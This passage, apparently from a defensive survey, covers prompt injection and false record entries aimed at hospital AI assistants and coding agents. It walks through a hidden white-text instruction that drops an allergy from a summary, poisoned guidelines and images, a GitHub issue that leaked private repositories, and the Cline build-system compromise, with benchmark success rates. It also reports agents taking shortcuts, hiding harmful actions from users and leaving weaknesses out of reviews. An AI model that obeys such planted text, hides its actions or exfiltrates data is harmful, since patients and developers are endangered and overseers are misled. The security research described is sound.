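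The one-patient limit has to apply to the MCP server's own token for the record system. If that token covers the whole hospital and the server doesn't check the patient ID, a narrow client token won't stop the server from retrieving the wrong patient's chart.

An access token limited to one patient is inconvenient for an infection control team reviewing a whole ward, because the team has to open each chart separately. It also doesn't protect the patient whose chart is open. Hostile text in that chart can still lead the assistant to write a dangerous draft, and the doctor has to notice the danger before signing.

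### A tool layer that records every step

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful design for reading records. Assistants in the benchmark audit past care, for example by determining whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. The database covers 364,627 patients, but the main tools retrieve only limited parts of one patient's record at a time. Assistants connect through MCP, and only the tool server has the database credentials. The benchmark also disables web access, which removes one obvious way to send data out.

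The system logs every tool call so that a reviewer can replay the investigation. The best of 16 assistants gave the right verdict in 76.1% of 750 cases. The logs helped reveal that the assistants had reached some correct verdicts through prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Excluding these verdicts lowered the assistants' accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points. When the record was not enough to answer a question, the assistants still gave a definite answer 21–55% of the time, which is a good reason to show clinicians the evidence behind a draft.

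When the main tools can't answer a question, assistants can use a read-only SQL interface to the database. Chatrath and colleagues cap its use and log it separately, but they describe the one-patient limit only for the main tools. A hospital should be careful about copying this exception, because without the same limit, a query could reach other patients' records.

Writing to the record needs further rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) gives examples that software outside the model can enforce, such as limiting each session to one patient. If a search finds several matching people, the software blocks everything except patient searches until only one remains. The assistant must also restate the patient's name and date of birth before any write. Some rules only check that a request includes a patient ID, so they would accept a valid ID for the wrong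 person. A token limited to one patient would catch that mistake.

### Privacy and medical device law

The minimum necessary standard in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, generally requires hospitals and insurers to use and disclose only the patient information needed for a given purpose. However, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) note in *Accessed, never disclosed* that the standard exempts treatment, and that organisations apply it through staff roles without reviewing each request. The standard therefore doesn't clearly require an assistant that helps with treatment to use an access token limited to one patient.

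Researchers tested a stricter rule, under which an assistant should retrieve identifying details only if the task needs them. In 374,000 trials on synthetic records, many prompts pressed the model to retrieve these details anyway. On tasks that didn't need them, three models retrieved them in 11–38% of trials, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. The strictest written policy reduced the three models' rates to 1–7%. In roughly half or more of the remaining unneeded retrievals, the final answer contained none of the identifying details, so a hospital that reviewed only answers would have missed the access.

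Checking each call before it ran removed nearly all of this hidden access for one model. A simple rule based on the type of task worked as well as a second model. These results are a best case, because the checks and the scoring used the same definition of necessity. The simple rule also works only if the software knows what type of task the clinician requested.

HIPAA's Security Rule applies to treatment too. It requires organisations to analyse risks, control access to electronic patient information and record activity in the systems that hold it. A hospital's MCP server for patient records is one of these systems. In January 2025, the US health department proposed making encryption and multi-factor authentication explicit requirements, with few exceptions.

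If an outside company runs the model and receives patient information on the hospital's behalf, HIPAA requires a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to report breaches. Keio University Hospital, which is subject to Japanese law, had a contract that barred its model provider from training on patient data. Such contracts don't stop a misled assistant from sending data to someone else. HIPAA generally doesn't cover records that patients themselves connect to a consumer assistant, because the company that runs the assistant isn't working for the hospital.

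The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to give developers more freedom. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

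An assistant that drafts an order and shows the doctor the relevant laboratory results has a reasonable case for this exemption. The case is much weaker if the assistant places the order itself, because the doctor doesn't get to review the recommendation first. An assistant that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

EU rules are stricter in some respects. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need, with no general exemption for treatment. They must also have a contract with any company that processes the data for them. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body, even if a doctor can review its reasoning. A product that is exempt in the United States may therefore need certification in Europe.

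The EU's AI Act adds requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight to AI systems that need this assessment. The original deadline was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to August 2028. The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will also require record systems to log access to patient data. Its main requirements for these systems apply from March 2029.

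## Hidden instructions and false entries in patient records

A narrow access token limits which records an assistant can read, but not who wrote them. Much of a hospital's record comes from people the hospital doesn't employ, and assistants often read other material alongside it:

- Patients fill in intake forms, send messages through the hospital's online portal and bring letters from other doctors.
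- Referring clinics send letters and test results, often as PDFs or scans. Software turns these into text, which may reach the assistant before anyone has compared it with the page.
- Outside imaging centres supply X-rays and scans on a disc or through a server.
- Staff type free-text notes and copy passages from older ones, so a false sentence can outlive the document it came from.
- Laboratories, pharmacies and home monitors feed data in automatically.
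- Guidelines and research papers sit beside the record in a library that the assistant searches.

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) assumes that an attacker who writes into a record has a staff account, a stolen account or control of a system that feeds the record. Some routes require much less access. For example, a patient who wants a stronger painkiller needs only their own portal login.

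*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, analyses attacks that corrupt a model by poisoning its training data. The attacks in this section are different because they work on a sound model.

### From a referral letter to a draft prescription

Suppose a woman with a severe penicillin allergy has an infected wound, and her local clinic refers her to a hospital. Someone with access to the clinic's letters hides an instruction in her referral letter, in white text on the white page, for any software that summarises the letter to leave out allergies. The hospital's AI assistant can read her chart and draft orders, but only a doctor can sign them.

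1. The hospital's software extracts the text of the letter, including the white line, and files it in her chart. The hospital could stop the attack here by also reading the text from a picture of the page and comparing the two versions. The white line would appear in only one of them.
2. A doctor asks for a summary, and the assistant reads the letter with the rest of the chart. A filter might catch the line because it addresses software, or the model might ignore it.
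3. The assistant writes a summary that omits the allergy. Ordinary software could prevent this by copying the allergy list from the record to the top of every summary, whatever the model writes.
4. The doctor asks for an antibiotic. The assistant works from its own summary and drafts an order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The record system could compare the drug with the allergy list and block the draft.
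5. The doctor reviews the draft and signs it. The doctor might remember the allergy or ask the patient. The pharmacist or the nurse who gives the drug might also catch the mistake.

By the time the assistant drafts the order, the hidden line has already caused the omission from the summary, and amoxicillin is a reasonable choice for the patient the summary describes. If the hospital saves that summary in the chart, the omission remains even after someone finds and deletes the letter, and an assistant that never saw the letter can repeat the mistake. The hospital then has to find everything written from the letter.

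### The same letter with a false test result

The attacker could instead add an ordinary, visible sentence saying that a supervised test dose in March ruled out the penicillin allergy. This is plausible because doctors do remove old allergy labels this way. The assistant then follows its instructions exactly, summarising the letter accurately and drafting a prescription for amoxicillin.

Comparing the page with the extracted text finds no difference, and a filter finds no instruction to remove. The allergy check still blocks the order unless someone has updated the allergy list based on the letter, but the doctor now has a good reason to override the check. The most reliable remedy is to get the test report from whoever performed the test. A doctor reading the letter without an assistant could make the same mistake, but the assistant makes the problem worse if it mentions the test in its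 summary and leaves out that the only evidence is one line in a letter.

*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) compared text written as commands with text that reads like a clinician's opinion. The researchers took 591 questions from US medical licensing exams and added to each one a passage arguing for a wrong answer. In one case, a note citing expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. An attack counted as successful if it changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen one.

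When several models discussed each case, the best existing defence against each attack stopped both kinds of passage that contained instructions, but the fake consensus note still succeeded in 31% of cases with a Qwen model and 44% with a Llama model. Discussion among the models offered little protection, as was the case for the trading agents that debated a false story. With Llama, attacks succeeded more often against the group (60.9%) than against a single model (52.2%).

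### Attacks through the user's own message

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open in December 2025, reports much higher success rates. The researchers simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran 12 scenarios three times per model with an attack and three times without. When the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added hidden text to the message. In some scenarios, this text used the patient's details to make a poor treatment sound suitable. In the most dangerous scenarios, it cited invented studies or guidelines.

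An attack counted as successful if the model's next reply recommended the unsafe treatment. This happened in 102 of 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%) and in four of 108 without one. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 69.4% of the attacked conversations.

The severity of the possible harm made little difference to how often the attacks succeeded. The success rate was 100% for moderate harm, such as recommending ginseng for diabetes, 93.3% for high harm and 91.7% for extremely high harm. The last two figures may be swapped, since their case counts don't match the paper's list of scenarios, but they differ by only 1.6 percentage points. Only Claude 3 Haiku consistently refused to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

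The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario five times each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attack worked all five times on GPT-5 and Gemini, and four times on Claude. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, so these trials are too few to rank the models. They do show that a strong model may recommend a notoriously dangerous drug despite its medical knowledge.

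The study is weak evidence about attacks through patient records because the hidden text was always in the user's message, which models learn to prioritize over documents. The flagship test simulated malicious code in the user's browser. This is a realistic danger for a doctor with a compromised browser extension, but instructions hidden in a referral letter would reach the model by a different route. The models also had no access to tools or records, and no clinician reviewed their advice.

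### Attacks through retrieved documents

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), a benchmark from February 2026, contains 9,697 test items built from medical exam questions and questions about research papers. About 87% are harmless or borderline questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse too much. Another 644 are direct attacks, with hostile text in the user's question. The remaining 582 are indirect attacks, in which the user's question is innocent but the model also receives a poisoned document, such as a false guideline update that raises a dose or plays down a warning. The main results come from a held-out set with 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks.

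A separate model, Qwen-2.5-72B, judged how much harm each answer could do, from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). The benchmark's main measure, the Clinical Harm Event Rate, counts only serious harm:

CHER₃ = attacked cases with severity 3 or 4 ÷ all attacked cases

The benchmark's attack success rate also counts severity 2, a moderate error that could mislead someone. These are some of the results without any added defence:

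| Model | Serious harm, direct attack | Serious harm, poisoned document | Moderate or worse, poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 65.7% | 7.8% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meditron-7B, a medical model | 98.5% | 54.7% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 0.0% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 0.0% | 54.7% |

The last two rows come from a small additional check in July 2026. Direct attacks caused serious harm more often than poisoned documents in every row, but the two also differed in topic. All the direct attacks concerned medication or emergencies, while all the poisoned documents concerned general information or guidelines. A wrong answer about chest pain is more likely to count as serious than a wrong answer about how to interpret a study.

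The exact percentages are also unreliable because they depend on the judge. When the judge's reply was unreadable, the benchmark counted the case as the worst kind of harm. For Meditron-7B, 59 of the 66 direct attacks behind the table's 98.5% figure were counted this way. When a smaller Qwen model acted as judge, the rate of serious harm from direct attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 59.7% to zero among readable ratings. The original judge also classified 81.2% of GPT-5.5's answers to poisoned documents as refusals and 40.6% as at least moderately harmful, so it put at least a fifth of them in both categories.

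Two physicians rated 300 answers and largely agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show that the judge's percentages are right. The most robust finding is that poisoned documents produced a larger share of moderate errors than direct attacks did. This held under different versions of the judge's instructions and different ways of counting unreadable replies.

MPIB always gives the model the poisoned document, so its figures leave out the chance of finding that document in a search:

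chance of harm = chance that the assistant retrieves the document × chance of harm once it does

If a poisoned guideline appeared in 1% of relevant searches and caused serious harm in 37.5% of those searches, about four relevant searches in 1,000 would end in serious harm. The assistant would almost always retrieve a referral letter, because the doctor wants the assistant to read it.

### Tests on assistants with hospital tools

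MPIB tests the answers that models give, but an assistant with tools can also place orders. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a simulated hospital with 22 MCP tools for tasks such as ordering tests, prescribing and billing. The user made a legitimate request, and an attacker's text reached the assistant through the simulated hospital's data or its tools. An automated check then determined whether the attacker had achieved a particular goal:

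| Attacker's goal | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe despite an allergy | 10.0% | 60.0% | 43.3% |
| Change the diagnosis | 50.0% | 10.7% | 75.0% |
| Order an unneeded expensive test | 84.6% | 0.0% | 61.5% |
| Prescribe an expensive drug | 86.2% | 31.0% | 89.7% |
| Order far too many tests | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect unnecessary personal data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
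| All goals | 37.5% | 16.6% | 49.1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall but was much worse than GPT-5.4 at respecting allergies, so a hospital shouldn't choose a model by its average score. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models accept instructions to ignore an allergy as plausible clinical judgment. In a separate test, the user directly told the assistant to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 66.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 31.0%. The attacks to add an expensive scan or drug probably succeeded for a similar reason, since each order can look defensible by itself, while dozens of tests for one patient look absurd.

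This experiment also compares the two attack routes better than MPIB does, because it used the same goals for both. When the attacker wrote the user's message, the overall success rate rose to 60.4% for GPT-5.4, 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The rates don't show how often a hostile letter would succeed, because an automated attacker had refined the attacks against another assistant and some of them used poisoned tool descriptions instead of patient data. In one of these, the description of a test-ordering tool contained an invented hospital policy requiring advanced imaging. GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed haemorrhoids but also ordered a colonoscopy and an MRI scan. The rates are also based on only about 30 cases per goal, and newer models may do better.

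Kearns tested attacks placed in the free-text fields of patient records, using an application that wrote medical reports with one of five small models. These attacks succeeded 42% of the time in the original design and 25% after a redesign that gave each assistant less data and fewer tools. Across these attacks and others through a poisoned reference library, the redesign cut the success rate of attempts to leak data or misuse tools from 21.7% to 2.5%. It was much less effective against attacks on the diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the report's conclusion about Covid-19. Tighter permissions can't remove the assistant's ability to report a diagnosis, because it needs that ability to do its job.

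### Instructions hidden in medical images

Models that read images can also follow instructions written in them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025) demonstrated this with 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. They added text telling the model to describe the organ as healthy, sometimes in tiny or nearly invisible letters, and ran 594 attacks on four models from 2024. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers in the original images and 89% under attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%.

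Using a second copy of the model to check for malicious content did not solve the problem. Instructing the model to behave ethically helped only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the rate of successful attacks fell from 64.8% to 27.8%. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside radiologists on unprotected discs, so an attacker may be able to alter an image before it reaches the hospital's systems.

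These models are now old, but *When Background Matters* (2026) contains examples of attacks that misdirected diagnoses by newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on mammograms, skin images and several kinds of scan. These examples were selected, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often they do.

### Evidence of harm to patients

None of these studies documents harm to a patient from hidden instructions or false entries aimed at an assistant. The experiments mostly used exam questions, simulated patients and anonymised images. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes a 2026 Korea JoongAng Daily article, *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds*, but it covers the JAMA Network Open experiment rather than an event in a clinic.

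This is weak reassurance, because if the woman with the penicillin allergy had a reaction, the hospital would probably record a prescribing error. Investigators would find the white line only if they examined the text the assistant had read, and they would have little reason to do so if the printed letter seemed normal.

### Clinical checks and where they fail

Hospitals have some checks that a general-purpose assistant lacks, because much of a patient's record is structured data and clinicians already separate their observations from their conclusions.

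An assistant can show the source entry beside each claim in a summary, so a doctor who reads that a patient takes warfarin can click through to the prescription. This exposes claims that the model invented or copied wrongly. Omitted facts have no link to check, so the hospital should display allergies, current drugs and other critical facts separately. Source links also make false entries look better supported. The link for the false allergy test leads to a real clinic letter containing the exact sentence in the summary.

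Checking orders against structured allergy and drug data is stronger protection because it doesn't rely on the model. For a patient allergic to penicillin, the check works only if the software recognises amoxicillin as a penicillin and the allergy is in the structured list, not just in a nurse's free-text note. The assistant also mustn't be able to edit the allergy list, or instructions in a hostile letter could lead it to remove the entry before the check runs. Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings may override a genuine one.

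Even a perfect allergy check would have missed many of the attacks in these experiments. An unnecessary MRI scan or an overpriced drug may not break any safety rule. The newborn exposed to HIV is a harder case because the harm came from the models no longer recommending a treatment, and software that only checks the orders placed can't detect a missing one. A hospital would need a separate rule to check that expected treatments were ordered, which is practical for some well-defined conditions but not for all of medicine.

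Sakib and colleagues designed a check for false judgments in patient records. After the assistant answers, a small model sorts the sentences in the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgment supports the answer, another model compares each judgment with the findings alone, so that a false note can't serve as evidence for itself. Software removes the judgments that fail, and the assistant answers again.

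On the exam questions, the check reduced the attack success rate from 22–61% to 4–7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on records without an attack. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases. The check also removed good advice that the model couldn't confirm. On one set of very hard questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the check. A hospital using the check could therefore lose a specialist's opinion in the cases where it most needs one.

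The check accepts findings as given, so it would probably miss the false allergy test, which looks like a finding because the attacker described an event and its result. It would probably miss an invented potassium level for the same reason. Sakib and colleagues say hospitals have to verify such data at its source, for example by comparing a laboratory value in a letter with the laboratory's own record.

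If the record system marks text that came from outside the hospital, the hospital can require confirmation before an outside letter changes an allergy or a dose, and the doctor can see when the only evidence for a test is a referral letter. The mark has to stay with the information when staff copy it into a progress note or the assistant summarizes it. Otherwise, the information may look like the hospital's own finding. Marking doesn't help against an insider or a stolen staff account, and it may have little effect on the model's output. The hospital also can't hide all outside text from the assistant, because a letter may contain the only record of a real allergy.

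## Hostile text in code repositories

A hospital can require a doctor to sign every order that an assistant drafts. Developers usually give a coding assistant more freedom, because they want it to change a program, run it, read the errors and try again without stopping to ask. It can usually reach:

- the project's source files, and often other files on the same computer
- a command line, where it can run most programs that the developer can run
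- saved credentials, such as cloud keys, database passwords and the token for the developer's GitHub account
- the network, which it needs for downloading packages and reading documentation
- the automated systems that test each change and release new versions.

Credentials build up in places that developers rarely check. If a developer approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the whole command, including any password in it, in the project folder. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in such files on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. No attacker caused these leaks, but an assistant misled by hostile text can read the same files on the developer's computer.

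An assistant can also work inside the build system with no developer present. GitHub's build system, GitHub Actions, runs a workflow, which is a list of automated steps, whenever something happens in a repository, such as someone filing a bug report. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to the GitHub Actions version of Claude Code. Assistants in such workflows sort bug reports, review proposed changes and fix failing tests, often with a token that lets them change the repository.

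### What outsiders can write

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, comment on issues, or submit a pull request (a proposed change to the project's files). An assistant that sorts issues or reviews pull requests has to read this text, so the project can't simply block it.

The project's own files are no safer if outsiders can write them. Coding assistants look for instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` for OpenAI's Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, where a team explains how to work on its project. Assistants give these files more authority than ordinary documentation, which is reasonable when the team wrote them. But a developer who downloads a stranger's repository also gets the stranger's instructions, and a pull request can add an instruction file to a project that had none. Test files and build settings are also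 risky because the assistant may run them.

People checking a repository may not see hostile text hidden in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's underlying text. GitHub never displays these comments, but an assistant usually receives them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a July 2026 bug report for Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI that looked ordinary on GitHub's website. A hidden comment contained instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to put a disguised copy of the workflow's GitHub token where a later step might publish it.

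Scanning the repository doesn't always help either. In *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, Udinmwen (2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme that used a repository with no malicious code. While trying to fix an error, Claude Code ran a command that the researchers had hidden in a DNS record, part of the internet's address system.

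### From a public issue to a private repository

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the best-known demonstration of this kind. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, who work at the security company, created a test user with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. The user had connected Claude Desktop to the official GitHub MCP server. The data then moved as follows:

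1. An attacker opens an issue in the public repository. It asks for information about the project's author and contains instructions for any assistant that reads it.
2. The user asks the assistant, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
3. The server returns the issues, and the attacker's text enters the conversation.
4. The assistant follows the instructions and requests the contents of the private repositories, which the server returns.
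5. The assistant opens a pull request in the public repository with the private information in it, where anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

The server worked as its developers intended at every step. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server acts through the user's account, which had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one. GitHub can't fix this by patching the server, because the server receives only permitted requests and has no way to detect that a stranger's issue caused some of them. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner note that many users choose "Always Allow".

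A token that covered only the public repository would have stopped the theft at step 4, because GitHub would have refused the assistant's request for private data. The attacker could still have made the assistant write something unwanted in the public repository. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, suggests a more flexible rule: the user keeps a broad token, but each session can use only one repository. The developer can then work on a private project in a separate session. This protection fails if private text passes between sessions some other way, such as through the assistant's saved memory.

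In July 2026, the security company Noma demonstrated a similar leak in GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's product for running assistants inside repositories. Levi's *GitLost* describes an issue written to look like a request from a sales executive. It led the agent to read a file in a private repository and post the contents as a public comment. The workflow had permission to read the organisation's other repositories. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent can by default read only the current repository and public ones, and needs an extra credential to read other private repositories. An organisation that kept the default would therefore not have exposed the file.

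### How often attacks on coding assistants succeed

Attack success rates in the four studies in the table below range from 0.5% to 84%, mainly because the researchers tested different attacks and counted success differently.

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) put attacks in rule files, which hold instructions for code editors such as Cursor. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted secret-stealing code in the test and configuration files of 20 real projects. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, 15 of them about coding. Isbarov and colleagues ran their attacks in live GitHub workflows, using temporary repositories.

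| Study | Assistant or model | Cases | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Your AI, My Shell* | Cursor, choosing its own model | 314 attacks, five kinds of project | The attacker's command ran | 66.9–84.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1,920 runs | The secret reached a test server | 8.6–45.5%, depending on the task |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | About 272,000 attempts | The model took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user | 0.5–8.5%, depending on the model |
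| Isbarov and colleagues, issue or pull request text | Nine Claude, GPT and Gemini models | 30 pairings of model and attack | The attacker's goal, such as a leaked token or misled review | 4 of 30 |
| Isbarov and colleagues, instruction file | The same nine models | 18 pairings of model and attack | The same | 14 of 18 |

The high figures for Cursor come from attacks placed in a file whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. A later summary of the same research, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), gives a wider range of 41–84%.

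The competition's rates look low partly because every failed experiment counts as an attempt. At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 tries for one success, and can file many issues on a public repository. However, the competitors could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. The rates also cover all 41 scenarios, not just the coding ones.

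In Zhu and colleagues' study, the attack's success depended most on what the user asked Codex to do. It succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, 24.9% when asked to install the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug. Running the tests can run the attacker's code directly, and a developer who typed the same test command would also have lost the secret. The study therefore measures the danger of running a stranger's code as well as that of hostile text. Adding security rules to the assistant's instructions produced more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

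A low attack success rate can also mean that an assistant completes fewer of the user's tasks. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), ordinary prompt injection succeeded in 23.3% of cases against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But under attack, Codex completed 70% of the user's tasks and Claude Code completed 36.7%.

In the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, most models ignored hostile instructions in a pull request's description, but many of the same models obeyed them in an instruction file. They obeyed because the workflow copies the pull request's files into its workspace before the assistant starts, and the assistant's software then loads the new instruction file as the project's own guidance. An outsider can therefore instruct the assistant that reviews their pull request before anyone has approved the changes. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted all of the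 attacks in the table. Each attack had only five runs, though, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%.

### Real attacks on build systems

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI and judged 496 of them exploitable, about one in 27. They examined the workflows but did not attack them. In 429 of the 496, an attacker could put the hostile text in the title or body of an issue. In most cases the danger came from an ordinary script that acted on the model's answer, so removing the model's own tools would not have been enough.

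The clearest real case involves Cline, a company that makes a coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, it added a Claude-based workflow to sort new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by opening an issue, and the assistant had a command line. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, explains how an issue could lead to an unauthorised release:

1. Text in the issue's title gets the assistant to run the attacker's code in the sorting workflow.
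2. This workflow can't change Cline's source code, but it shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that publishes nightly releases. The attacker's code pushes the genuine files out of the cache and leaves altered ones in their place.
3. The release workflow loads the altered files, which gives the attacker access to Cline's publishing credentials.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February, then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, without the user's consent. That version stayed available for about eight hours.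 Khan warned in *Clinejection* that the flaw could also have let an attacker send malware to millions of developers through Cline's editor extensions.

The thief probably used prompt injection, though SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test issues from a suspected attacker on 31 January, more than a week before Khan's publication, which suggests that someone else had already found the flaw.

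Such attacks appear to be rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026 and found 43 hidden attacks on AI agents. More than half targeted an agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the workflow. The targets included projects at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an attack in a visible issue title, like the one in the Cline case.

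There is no evidence that any of these 43 attempts succeeded. When Nakibly and Babo replayed them with simulated tools, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast OpenAI model, carried out eight of the attacks. Four other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, carried out none. Luna's result matters because a project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model. No attack worked on any model when the hidden comments were removed. However, removing all such comments may break a project's own systems, because many projects use hidden notes to coordinate their agents.

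Attackers have also tried to reach assistants on developers' own computers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the security company Forever found a hostile `AGENTS.md` on a customer's machine. The file contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever's software blocked the attempt. In Forever's own tests, Codex followed the instructions more than 90% of the time. A different attack, which sent the user's login token to the attacker, worked on Claude Code about half the time.

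### Stolen secrets, destructive commands and vulnerable code

The evidence is strongest for the theft of secrets. Researchers have demonstrated it in live systems, 19 of the 43 hidden attacks on GitHub aimed to steal secrets, and the Cline case involved a real stolen credential.

The evidence for destructive commands is less direct. The Cursor tests show that assistants do run attackers' commands, and such a command could delete a database as easily as copy a password. But none of the 43 attacks tried to destroy anything. Thieves can sell or reuse a stolen key, but they usually gain nothing by deleting a stranger's files. Someone with a grudge against a company might want to destroy its data.

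Large experiments have tested whether hostile text can make assistants write vulnerable code, but there are few real attempts. Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, wrote 750 issues from 150 real repair tasks. Each issue described a genuine bug and added a plausible requirement that would create a security hole, such as a helper function that runs whatever command it finds in a setting. An attack succeeded if the assistant's code passed the project's tests, contained the intended hole and connected it to the rest of the program. Attacks succeeded in 51.7% of cases on average across GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R.

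That figure probably overstates the danger. The researchers kept only issues that had already led another model to insert the hole. The holes also take their input from environment variables, settings on the computer that runs the program, and anyone who can change those often has considerable access already. However, the same issues worked unchanged on several models, whereas the attack in an earlier study, *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), refined each issue by trial and error on the agent's own patches.

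This attack is hard to block because the assistant is supposed to do what the issue asks. An assistant that ignored every request from outsiders would fix few bugs in a public project. Automated scanners that checked the finished code missed most of the successful malicious patches. Semgrep flagged 32–40% of them and Bandit 10–13%. Combining scans with model reviews of both the issue and the code gave the right verdict 65.9% of the time.

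An attacker can also mislead the reviewer. In one of the tests by Isbarov and colleagues, a pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness, along with a `CLAUDE.md` file claiming that another team reviewed that kind of code. Claude left the weakness out of its review, but reported it when the researchers removed the file.

One of the 43 real attacks was an attempt to plant a backdoor, though little was at stake. A user of a small game bot requested a new command that would secretly award them a million points, and asked the coding agent to hide the award during review.

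A security hole in an assistant's code doesn't prove that anyone attacked the assistant. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code passed its checks but was insecure. In 52 of them, the agent had introduced a new vulnerability without any attacker. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents copy weaknesses from existing code into new code, so if an attacker gets one flawed function accepted, an assistant may reproduce it elsewhere. The agents often recognised these weaknesses when asked to review their own work, which is a good reason to make review a separate step.

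### Limiting the damage

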